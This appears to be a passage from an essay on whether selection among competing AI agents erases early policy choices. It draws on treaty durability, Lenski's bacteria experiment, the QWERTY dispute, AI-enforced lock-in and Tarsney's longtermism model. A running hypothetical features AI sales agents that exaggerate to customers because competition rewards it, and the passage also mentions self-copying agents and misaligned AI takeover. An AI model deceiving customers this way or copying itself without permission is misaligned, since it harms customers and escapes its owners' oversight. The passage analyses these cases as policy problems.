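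This calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk might fall. Once firms have replaced their equipment and forgotten the old methods, few have any reason to go back to CFCs. If the yearly risk of collapse started at 1% and halved every century, the treaty would have about a 13% chance of lasting forever. Countries can also repair an agreement that fails. If the treaty lasted a century on average before breaking down and took ten years to restore, it would be in force about 91% of the time.

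The fatalist can answer that with AI the risk is more likely to rise, because the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Repair is also possible only if the first failure leaves someone able to do it. The illegal CFC-11 did limited harm before scientists exposed it, because damage to the ozone layer grows with the amount released. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even enforcement as good as that for nuclear power would not be enough. If twenty developers each had a 1% chance of breaking an agreement in a given year, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did. That developer might also be a rival of the kind Carlsmith fears, with whom no bargain is possible.

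Whether one defector can bring down a treaty depends on how quickly the others can respond. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's defection because North Korea's few bombs did not let it overpower anyone. A population of AI agents that doubled every week would be about a thousand times larger after ten weeks, so a five-year delay in detection, as happened with CFC-11, would be far too long. A defector with only a small stock of chips could not sustain that growth, and the others might have time to act.

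Grace argues that a delay can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. A temporary ban can also be enough to solve a problem. The ozone treaty, for example, only has to hold until the old chemicals have cleared from the atmosphere, which will take several more decades, and by then few people may want to make them. Selection among AI agents, however, has no point after which a ban would be unnecessary.

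## Starting conditions that last and starting conditions that fade

Suppose governments agree to restrain competition among AI agents, and the agreement collapses after twenty years. If competition then erases every effect of those years, the agreement will only have delayed the outcome. But it could make a permanent difference if the agents, laws and owners in place when it ends shape everything that follows.

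Biologists call a similar pattern a founder effect, in which the few first members of a population have a lasting influence on its make-up. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a rare gene, and fifty people leave to settle an island. If one of the fifty happens to carry the gene, it starts out twenty times as common on the island as at home. The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have unusually many cases of a rare form of dwarfism, which geneticists have traced to a couple who arrived in 1744.

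Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on early events, even after the causes of those events are gone. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A new railway nearly always uses the gauge of the lines it connects to, even if its engineers would prefer another, so that trains can run straight through. Once the track is laid, a company has little reason to change its gauge unless its neighbours do too.

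### Two models

Under plain selection, a head start makes no difference in the end. If a variant's growth advantage is 1% per generation, its ratio to everything else grows by about 1% each time. To rise from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes

t = ln(9,801) / 0.01 ≈ 920 generations.

If the variant starts at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it needs about 1,380 generations. So making it a hundred times rarer at the start delays it by 460 generations, or about nine years if a generation lasts a week. Exaggeration spreads much faster in the earlier sales firm example, because exaggerators have a 20% advantage. If the firm had started with 99 honest agents instead of 90, the takeover would have come only thirteen weeks later.

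The Pólya urn behaves very differently. It is the model behind the economist W. Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns, which arise when a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

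Early draws affect the final share much more than later ones. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up with the majority. Adding one extra red ball to the urn at the start raises red's expected final share from 50% to 67%, but adding it when there are 500 balls of each colour raises that share to only 50.05%. The first draw removes a third of the variance in the final share, and the first ten together remove five sixths.

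However, this works only because neither colour is better. If each red ball were 1% more likely to come up than each blue one, red's share would approach 100%, though extremely slowly. For an early lead to hold against a better rival, the leader has to gain more than its proportional share of new balls. Arthur also studied this stronger kind of feedback.

Suppose each colour's chance depends on the square of its number, so that a colour with twice as many balls is four times as likely to come up. A colour that is 1% better then tends to gain ground only once it has about 49.8% of the balls. One that is twice as good needs 33%, and one that is ten times as good needs 9%. Strong feedback can therefore protect an early leader from slightly better rivals, but a much better rival can gain ground from a small share.

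### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh broth, where the bacteria double between six and seven times. They also freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive the ancestors and make them compete with their descendants.

The populations have mostly evolved alike. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that fitness rose in all twelve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their cells also became larger, and all of them lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* cites an earlier analysis in which fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations.

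But one population found a second source of food, citrate. The broth contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, and *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. The citrate is there by historical accident. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, explain that the recipe dates from 1950, when citrate helped researchers isolate certain mutants with penicillin. Later laboratories didn't need so much citrate but kept the recipe.

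In January 2003 one of the flasks turned unusually cloudy. The researchers suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample, but it turned cloudy again within three weeks. Bacteria that could feed weakly on citrate had appeared by about generation 31,500, and descendants that were better at it had then multiplied. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that the other eleven populations still can't feed on citrate.

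Blount tested whether the ability to use citrate came from one extremely rare mutation or depended on the population's earlier history. He revived bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again. No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, so at least one earlier mutation had made this ability more likely to evolve.

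Leon and colleagues inserted the key genetic change into older strains. It seems to have increased the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, but it harmed 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of them it cut fitness by more than a fifth. They conclude that citrate use could not get established early on because mutants that were better at using glucose crowded it out. Some of those successful mutations then made the first step towards citrate use harmful, so selection for immediate gains blocked a much larger gain, at least for a while.

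The experiment therefore supports fatalism only in part. Traits that were immediately useful and easy to reach evolved in every flask, but a trait that required several steps in the right order evolved in only one. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* also reports both extreme parallelism and frequent dependence on earlier mutations in bacteria that had run out of food.

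A fatalist can reply that rare events happen eventually. Blount describes a study of bryozoans, tiny sea animals that live in colonies, in which two innovations could evolve only after a certain kind of spine had. The innovations took another 22 million and 33 million years to appear, but both evolved several times. Long coexistence does not guarantee survival either. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that bacteria unable to use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out.

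### The keyboard dispute

The best-known claim that an early accident decided a market comes from the economic historian Paul David, who used the standard typewriter keyboard as his example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He gave three conditions for path dependence: the parts of a system have to work together, a technique becomes more worthwhile as more people use it, and investments are hard to undo. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it.

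In the usual story of the QWERTY keyboard, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys partly to stop them jamming. The typist Frank McGurrin won a typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888 on a QWERTY machine, supposedly because nobody else could type by touch, but people credited the keyboard. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was faster. A US Navy study during the Second World War found that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days, yet hardly anyone switched.

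*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, makes the same case for a general audience. Newspapers of the time described other touch typists, including one who reached 126 words a minute on a different layout. A Navy study of the two layouts measured its two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY typists' reported gains by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the study himself.

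A government study in the 1950s found the opposite of the Navy's result. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, but the study had better controls than the Navy's. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems their users faced.

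If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY is a poor example of a market stuck with a bad product. It may still be an example of path dependence, because early events can decide between two products that are about equally good. In one small study described in Reason, typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of training on the Dvorak layout. Even if the new layout caused the whole gain, a typist would need about 4,000 hours of typing to recover the training time.

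*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* argues that an inferior standard can be stable if the cost of switching exceeds the gain. A larger gain can overcome that cost, and Liebowitz and Margolis point out that consumers left DOS for Windows. QWERTY's survival therefore gives little reason to expect an early standard for AI agents to survive against a much more productive rival.

### Preserving a goal on purpose

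Bacteria can't try to preserve their way of life, but the owners of an AI system can. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They set out five views of the long-run future:

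- Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure will turn intelligent life into whatever reproduces best.
- Moral reflection will lead intelligent life to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- What intelligent beings will do over the next thousand years will never be predictable.
- Many features of society could become stable for millions of years, in many different forms, so the long run depends on what happens early.

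Fatalists about selection hold the Darwinian view that competition eventually erases starting conditions. Finnveden and his co-authors defend the view that starting conditions can last, though only as a claim about what is feasible. They accept that there could still be a strong tendency towards extinction, Darwinian competition or moral agreement.

They first argue that an institution could store its goals as a complete artificial mind and consult it about new cases, whereas a written constitution doesn't show how its drafters would have judged a problem they never imagined. Keeping many copies would protect that mind from damage. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular bit of data wrong. A majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among nine copies about once in 80 million times.

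Exact copying also weakens selection by removing the variation it needs. But agents that work in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals even if every computer runs perfectly.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could guard against drift by regularly resetting its agents to a tested state, or by having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers. An institution that feared change enough could even stop all philosophical inquiry. They think an institution could probably eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but they say they can't rule out every source.

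Past governments have fallen to foreign armies, rebellions, succession crises and new technologies. A dominant institution run by loyal AI systems might avoid all of these. It could survive an asteroid or a volcanic winter by keeping copies in many places and using power sources that don't depend on the sun. The main remaining threats are a powerful alien civilization, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that affects the whole universe. The three researchers are unsure whether a cyberattack could do more damage in a highly centralized world.

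Their argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. That power makes alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, easier to solve, because the institution can ban unaligned systems and doesn't have to match their efficiency. But the fatalist can reasonably reply that the argument explains how a winner could keep its power, and that competition may already have determined what kind of values the winner has.

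### Whether early effects wash out

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which responds to the objection that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing people do now will predictably affect the very long run because the effects will fade. He accepts that history has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before it settles.

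He thinks advanced AI could remove several causes of that flux, including the death of rulers. Developers may be able to choose the preferences of the next AI systems, and people might edit their own minds. A zealot, for example, could make his faith immune to evidence. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once nothing important was left to invent, and conquest would stop if one group ruled everyone or if defence became much easier than attack.

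These last two possibilities are also among Guive Assadi's conditions for a chosen future. MacAskill and Assadi have since written an essay together, *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought's *William MacAskill* page dates to January 2026.

A government could gain permanent control without having the technology for it at the start. If it is secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". As with a treaty, such a government can last forever only if its risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

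MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgment that depends on AGI arriving fairly soon and causing very rapid technological progress. The first draw from the two-ball urn happens to reduce the variance in the final share of red by the same fraction.

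A fatalist can accept nearly all of MacAskill's mechanisms, because most of them would either end competition or preserve its outcome. They count against fatalism only if people can influence who holds power, and with what values, before one of them takes effect. MacAskill thinks people can, and suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long run if the United States leads in AI and builds their liberal ideals into institutions that AI enforces.

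### Which early advantages hold up

Starting with a larger number of well-behaved agents gives the weakest protection, as the thirteen-week delay in the sales firm suggests. A head start in wealth lasts longer but also fades if rivals save more. Suppose one group of owners begins with 90% of all capital and earns 4% a year after spending. If the others earn 5%, they catch up after about 230 years. If both groups grow at the same rate and the law protects their property, the original shares can last indefinitely, as in the urn.

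Eliminating a harmful variant is more promising. If a regulator fines the firm's exaggerators 3 a week, their expected number falls below half an agent after about thirty weeks, so the last one has probably gone. The regulator could then drop the fine, and honesty would persist until somebody created another exaggerator. Exaggerators would then take about 25 weeks to regain half the places. How long the benefit lasts therefore depends on how hard the variant is to reinvent. In Lenski's flasks, citrate use took more than 30,000 generations to appear, but a developer can make a sales agent exaggerate by changing a sentence in its instructions.

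Laws hold up better because they change which variants grow, but they work only while someone enforces them. Enforcing a law temporarily can build support for keeping it. Makers of CFC substitutes had little reason to go back to the old chemicals, and firms that had built their business around honest agents might likewise lobby to keep a fine on exaggeration. If AI systems enforced a law, as Finnveden and his co-authors imagine, it might stay in force after everyone who voted for it had died.

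Increasing returns can keep a rule in place with much less enforcement. Suppose outside auditors check some sales agents, which then earn 10 a week, while unaudited agents would earn 12 if every customer accepted them. If a quarter of customers refuse unaudited agents, those agents earn only 9, less than audited ones. If fewer than one in six refuse, unaudited agents earn more. Refusing is easy for customers when most agents have passed an audit, and inconvenient when few have. The same market could therefore settle into either of two stable states, one where most agents are audited and one where few are. An early law could determine which, even if governments later repealed it.

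An arrangement like this can survive selection within a market but may still lose to a more productive market elsewhere. Early choices are therefore most likely to last when several arrangements are about equally productive, or when nobody outside can compete. If safety rules for AI agents cost little, the first countries to adopt them might set a standard that others had no strong reason to abandon. Expensive rules would need continued enforcement even if they were adopted early.

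## How each response ranks present safety work

Some early rules for AI agents will fade once nobody enforces them, but a few may have lasting effects. People who disagree about how often such rules last also tend to disagree about what work to prioritize today. The options include training individual systems to behave well, limiting competition, protecting people and any digital minds that can suffer, setting early rules about conduct and ownership, and speeding up AI development. The table shows what each response implies for these five kinds of work, though individual writers differ.

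| Response | Aligning individual systems | Limiting competition | Welfare now | Early rules and ownership | Speeding AI up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | Harmful if it ties AIs to a failing culture | Mostly harmful | Secondary | Useful if they expose AIs to markets | Some reason to |
| Near-term welfare | Useful where systems do harm now | Only for benefits that come soon | First priority | Useful if people gain soon | Disputed |
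| Shape the start | Useful in the first generations | Useful even if temporary | Secondary | First priority | Usually not |
| Succession | Only towards a worthy successor, if at all | Mostly harmful | Should include AIs | Rights for AIs | Usually yes |
| Intervene | Necessary but not enough | First priority | Secondary | Useful if they last | Usually not |

Alignment ranks high under most responses because some of its benefits are immediate. A sales agent that doesn't exaggerate saves customers money in its first week, so even someone who expects honest agents to die out within a century can value it. Interventionists value it too, but they would spend the next dollar on a regulator that fines exaggeration, because competition rewards owners who tell their obedient agents to exaggerate.

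People can support rules on ownership for two reasons, either of which is enough. A rule that gives former workers a share of the income from AI makes them better off the next month, and if shares of capital tend to last, it also affects who has influence centuries later.

Protecting digital minds is more divisive. If AI systems can suffer, a law against overworking or deleting them might prevent a great deal of suffering. But Hanson fears that this kind of law would shield AIs from the markets he hopes will keep them adaptive.

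### Agreement about extinction

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a reason to prevent sudden human extinction. People who want to adapt need descendants to carry on what they value, and people who want to steer need humans alive to do it. For those who care only about the near term, the reason is that extinction would kill everyone now alive.

A successionist who would accept the loss of humanity still has reason to prevent a nuclear war that came before machines could maintain themselves, because it would leave no successor. The same person may see nothing terrible in a takeover by capable AI. By contrast, in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats both human extinction and takeover by a misaligned AI as futures with roughly no value. He also argues for the complementary aim of improving the futures in which people survive, which is close to the aim of those who want to shape starting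 conditions.

Some people who prioritize reducing suffering are another exception. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided the settlers. He encourages people to work on making a spacefaring future more humane if it happens, rather than on ensuring it happens. Because many others care deeply about humanity's survival and spread, he proposes a bargain in which people like him don't obstruct space settlement and receive stronger safeguards against future suffering in return.

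### If selection erases today's influence

Brian Tomasik's other essays suggest a near-term response to selection. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) leaves open whether competition or a unified government will decide the future. He calls the present an "age of spandrels". Spandrels are by-products that selection did not favour for their own sake, and he thinks most art, science and social norms roughly fit that description. Quirks of human feeling therefore now have an unusual influence on the future. If Hanson is right that life near subsistence will return, Tomasik expects concern for the powerless to fade.

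Like Carlsmith, he thinks cooperation is more likely to last than kindness to the weak, since animals, or simple programs that might suffer, can offer nothing in return. He accepts Paul Christiano's argument that patient altruists could stay competitive, but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and armies also plan well, and a rich egoist who hopes to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist.

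Ending competition would not end suffering. A government in full control might run simulations of evolution, with the misery evolution involves, or build learning systems that suffer when they make mistakes. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but someone who shares his concerns can't treat limiting competition as a substitute for protecting whoever lives in that future.

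In another essay, *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik asks whether any civilization could stop its values from changing. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that studies its ancestors, notices that tails have been getting longer, and predicts that they will keep getting longer forever. People who expect moral concern to keep widening may be making the same mistake.

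Intelligent agents have a strong reason to protect their goals, since one that loves books would resist any change that made it enjoy burning them. But agents that keep improving themselves have many chances to change a goal by mistake. If each redesign has a one in a million chance of altering a goal, the goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand redesigns but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, adds that even AIs with well-protected values would gain and lose influence as they competed, so the overall mix of values would still drift.

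Neither essay tells readers what to do now, but an argument for improving near-term welfare follows easily. If selection will eventually erase every trace of today's reforms, those reforms have no value in the very long run, but they can still reduce suffering now. If a vaccine spares a child a painful illness this year, nothing that selection favors in a million years can undo that benefit. The same would be true if developers spared an AI system from suffering.

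The argument, however, needs more than an unpredictable future. Suppose a group that owns 1% of all capital has a 1% chance of eventually owning everything. Nobody can say who will win, but doubling the group's capital doubles its chance. Tomasik concedes that promoting some values over others can have large expected effects in a world like this, as long as the competing values stay the same. He worries more that the values will mutate beyond recognition. He leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve but calls the question very unclear, so his view falls well short of the certainty a strict fatalist needs.

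### A small chance that a benefit lasts

Being nearly certain that influence fades can have very different implications from being completely certain. The philosopher Tarsney offers a way to calculate the difference in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022). Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney asks whether it survives the objection that such effects are almost impossible to predict.

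In his simpler model, someone puts the world into a better state, and at a constant yearly rate r an event may occur after which it no longer matters that they did. The event can destroy the benefit, or it can produce the same benefit without their help. The chance that their action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt). A benefit of one unit a year is therefore worth, in total,

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r.

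Suppose a law on AI agents would collapse at a rate of 1% a year, and that without it somebody else would pass a similar law at a rate of 4% a year. Then r is 0.05, and passing the law is worth 20 units. An advocate who counted only the risk of collapse would value it at 100 units.

Now suppose a person is 99% confident that competition wipes out such benefits at a rate of 0.01 a year, which makes the law worth 100 units. The person gives the remaining 1% to a rate of 0.000001, which makes it worth a million. The expected value is

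0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 units,

and about 99% of that comes from the case the person thinks unlikely. Averaging the two rates first would give a value of only 101, which is why a single best guess about r can be so misleading.

Thinking that fatalism is probably true is therefore not enough to justify turning to the near term. If the same money could buy 1,000 units of welfare this year, the law would still be worth ten times as much. The near-term choice would be better only if the person were more than 99.9% confident that the law's benefit fades quickly.

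Tarsney applies the model to a choice between spending $1 million on public health in poor countries and spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He estimates that the public health spending would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the extinction spending, he assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for the next thousand years, could raise the probability of surviving that period by one percentage point. On that assumption, $1 million would raise the probability by about two in 100 trillion.

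With these figures, if people never leave the solar system, reducing extinction risk is the better choice only if r is below about one in 80 million a year. If people settle other stars, survival becomes more valuable over time and the threshold rises to about one in 7,400 a year. Tarsney chose figures unfavorable to longtermism. If $1 million instead lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and future civilization near the Sun produced a hundred times as much welfare as today's, the threshold would be 0.6% a year even if people never settled other stars.

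These calculations are about survival, and laws and values may be less durable. An earlier version of the paper, *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020), concludes that reforms of institutions or values are easier to undo than the prevention of extinction, and easier to achieve later if missed now. Both differences raise r, which counts against ranking early rules above preventing extinction.

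The same version describes a possibility that favours the fatalist, in which a large civilization lasts for a very long time but moves unpredictably between good and bad conditions. Preventing extinction would then have a lasting effect, but perhaps not a valuable one. Similarly, a fatalist who expects selection to drive every surviving civilization to the same poor end should value survival mainly for the sake of people who live before that happens.

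### Small chances and weak efforts

Many people distrust any argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Tarsney shares some of this unease and suggests a rough test, which is to leave out the best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and see how much has to be left out before the ranking changes. In the example of the law, leaving out the best 1% lowers the expected value to about 100 units, so 1,000 units of welfare now would rank higher.

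But a 1% chance is not minuscule. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The charge of fanaticism is much stronger against Tarsney's $1 million grant, whose chance of making any difference is about two in 100 trillion. He notes that most of the grant's advantage might also depend on other unlikely assumptions, which would make the combined probability perhaps one in a billion billion. He adds that people can reasonably disagree about these probabilities by many orders of magnitude.

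Someone can also choose near-term work without comparing expected values. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding considers the idea that nobody has any clue which actions make the long-term future better or worse. He is skeptical of it, but argues that even people who accept it, and who get no guidance from weighing consequences, can plausibly reduce suffering as a matter of virtue. The value of r is irrelevant to them. This makes the near-term response a respectable choice, but it gives no reason to change course to someone who wants to do as much good as possible over all time.

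Assadi's doubt about tractability is more damaging to the case for steering. Assadi suggests that efforts to steer are probably weakest where selection is strongest, whereas the example assumed that anyone who wanted the law could have it.

Suppose the law's supporters have only a 1% chance of getting it passed if the benefits fade. If the benefits last, they have a 10% chance, but nine times out of ten somebody else would have passed the law anyway. Their effort then makes a difference only 1% of the time in either case. The expected value falls from 10,099 units to about 101, so the 1,000 units of welfare now are the better choice. The person is as confident in fatalism as before, but more realistic about what a campaign can achieve.

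People may lack influence over the far future because nothing they could do would help, which is close to strict fatalism, or because they can't tell which actions would help, which Tarsney finds much more plausible. He imagines someone who knows the true chances of every outcome and writes a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. It is hard to believe that this person could do nothing for the far future. If ignorance is the main obstacle, research into which rules and institutions last should be a present priority, alongside the work in the table.

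### What an interventionist must still show

An interventionist has to do more than say that the far future is large and that fatalism might be false. Tarsney lists four requirements for a lasting improvement, and each applies to a particular measure, such as a fine on exaggeration by AI agents. A world with the fine has to be significantly better than one without it. A campaign has to make the fine noticeably more likely. The fine, or the honesty it produces, has to survive competition from places that don't have it. And the same result must be unlikely to come about soon without the campaign.

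The interventionist also has to show that the measure is more likely to help than to harm, because a low r makes the effects of mistakes last too. If a measure has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm for equally long, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. At even odds its expected value is zero, however long the effects last. This matters most for proposals such as a world government, which could become the lasting tyranny that Assadi warns about.

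Measures that bring benefits soon need far less proof. Audits that catch dishonest agents help customers this year, and a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves protects people alive today. If those benefits cover the cost, the interventionist only has to show that the measure is unlikely to do lasting harm. A treaty that is expensive now and brings benefits only over many centuries would have to meet all of Tarsney's requirements, and its supporters would also have to explain why the money should not go to people who need help today.
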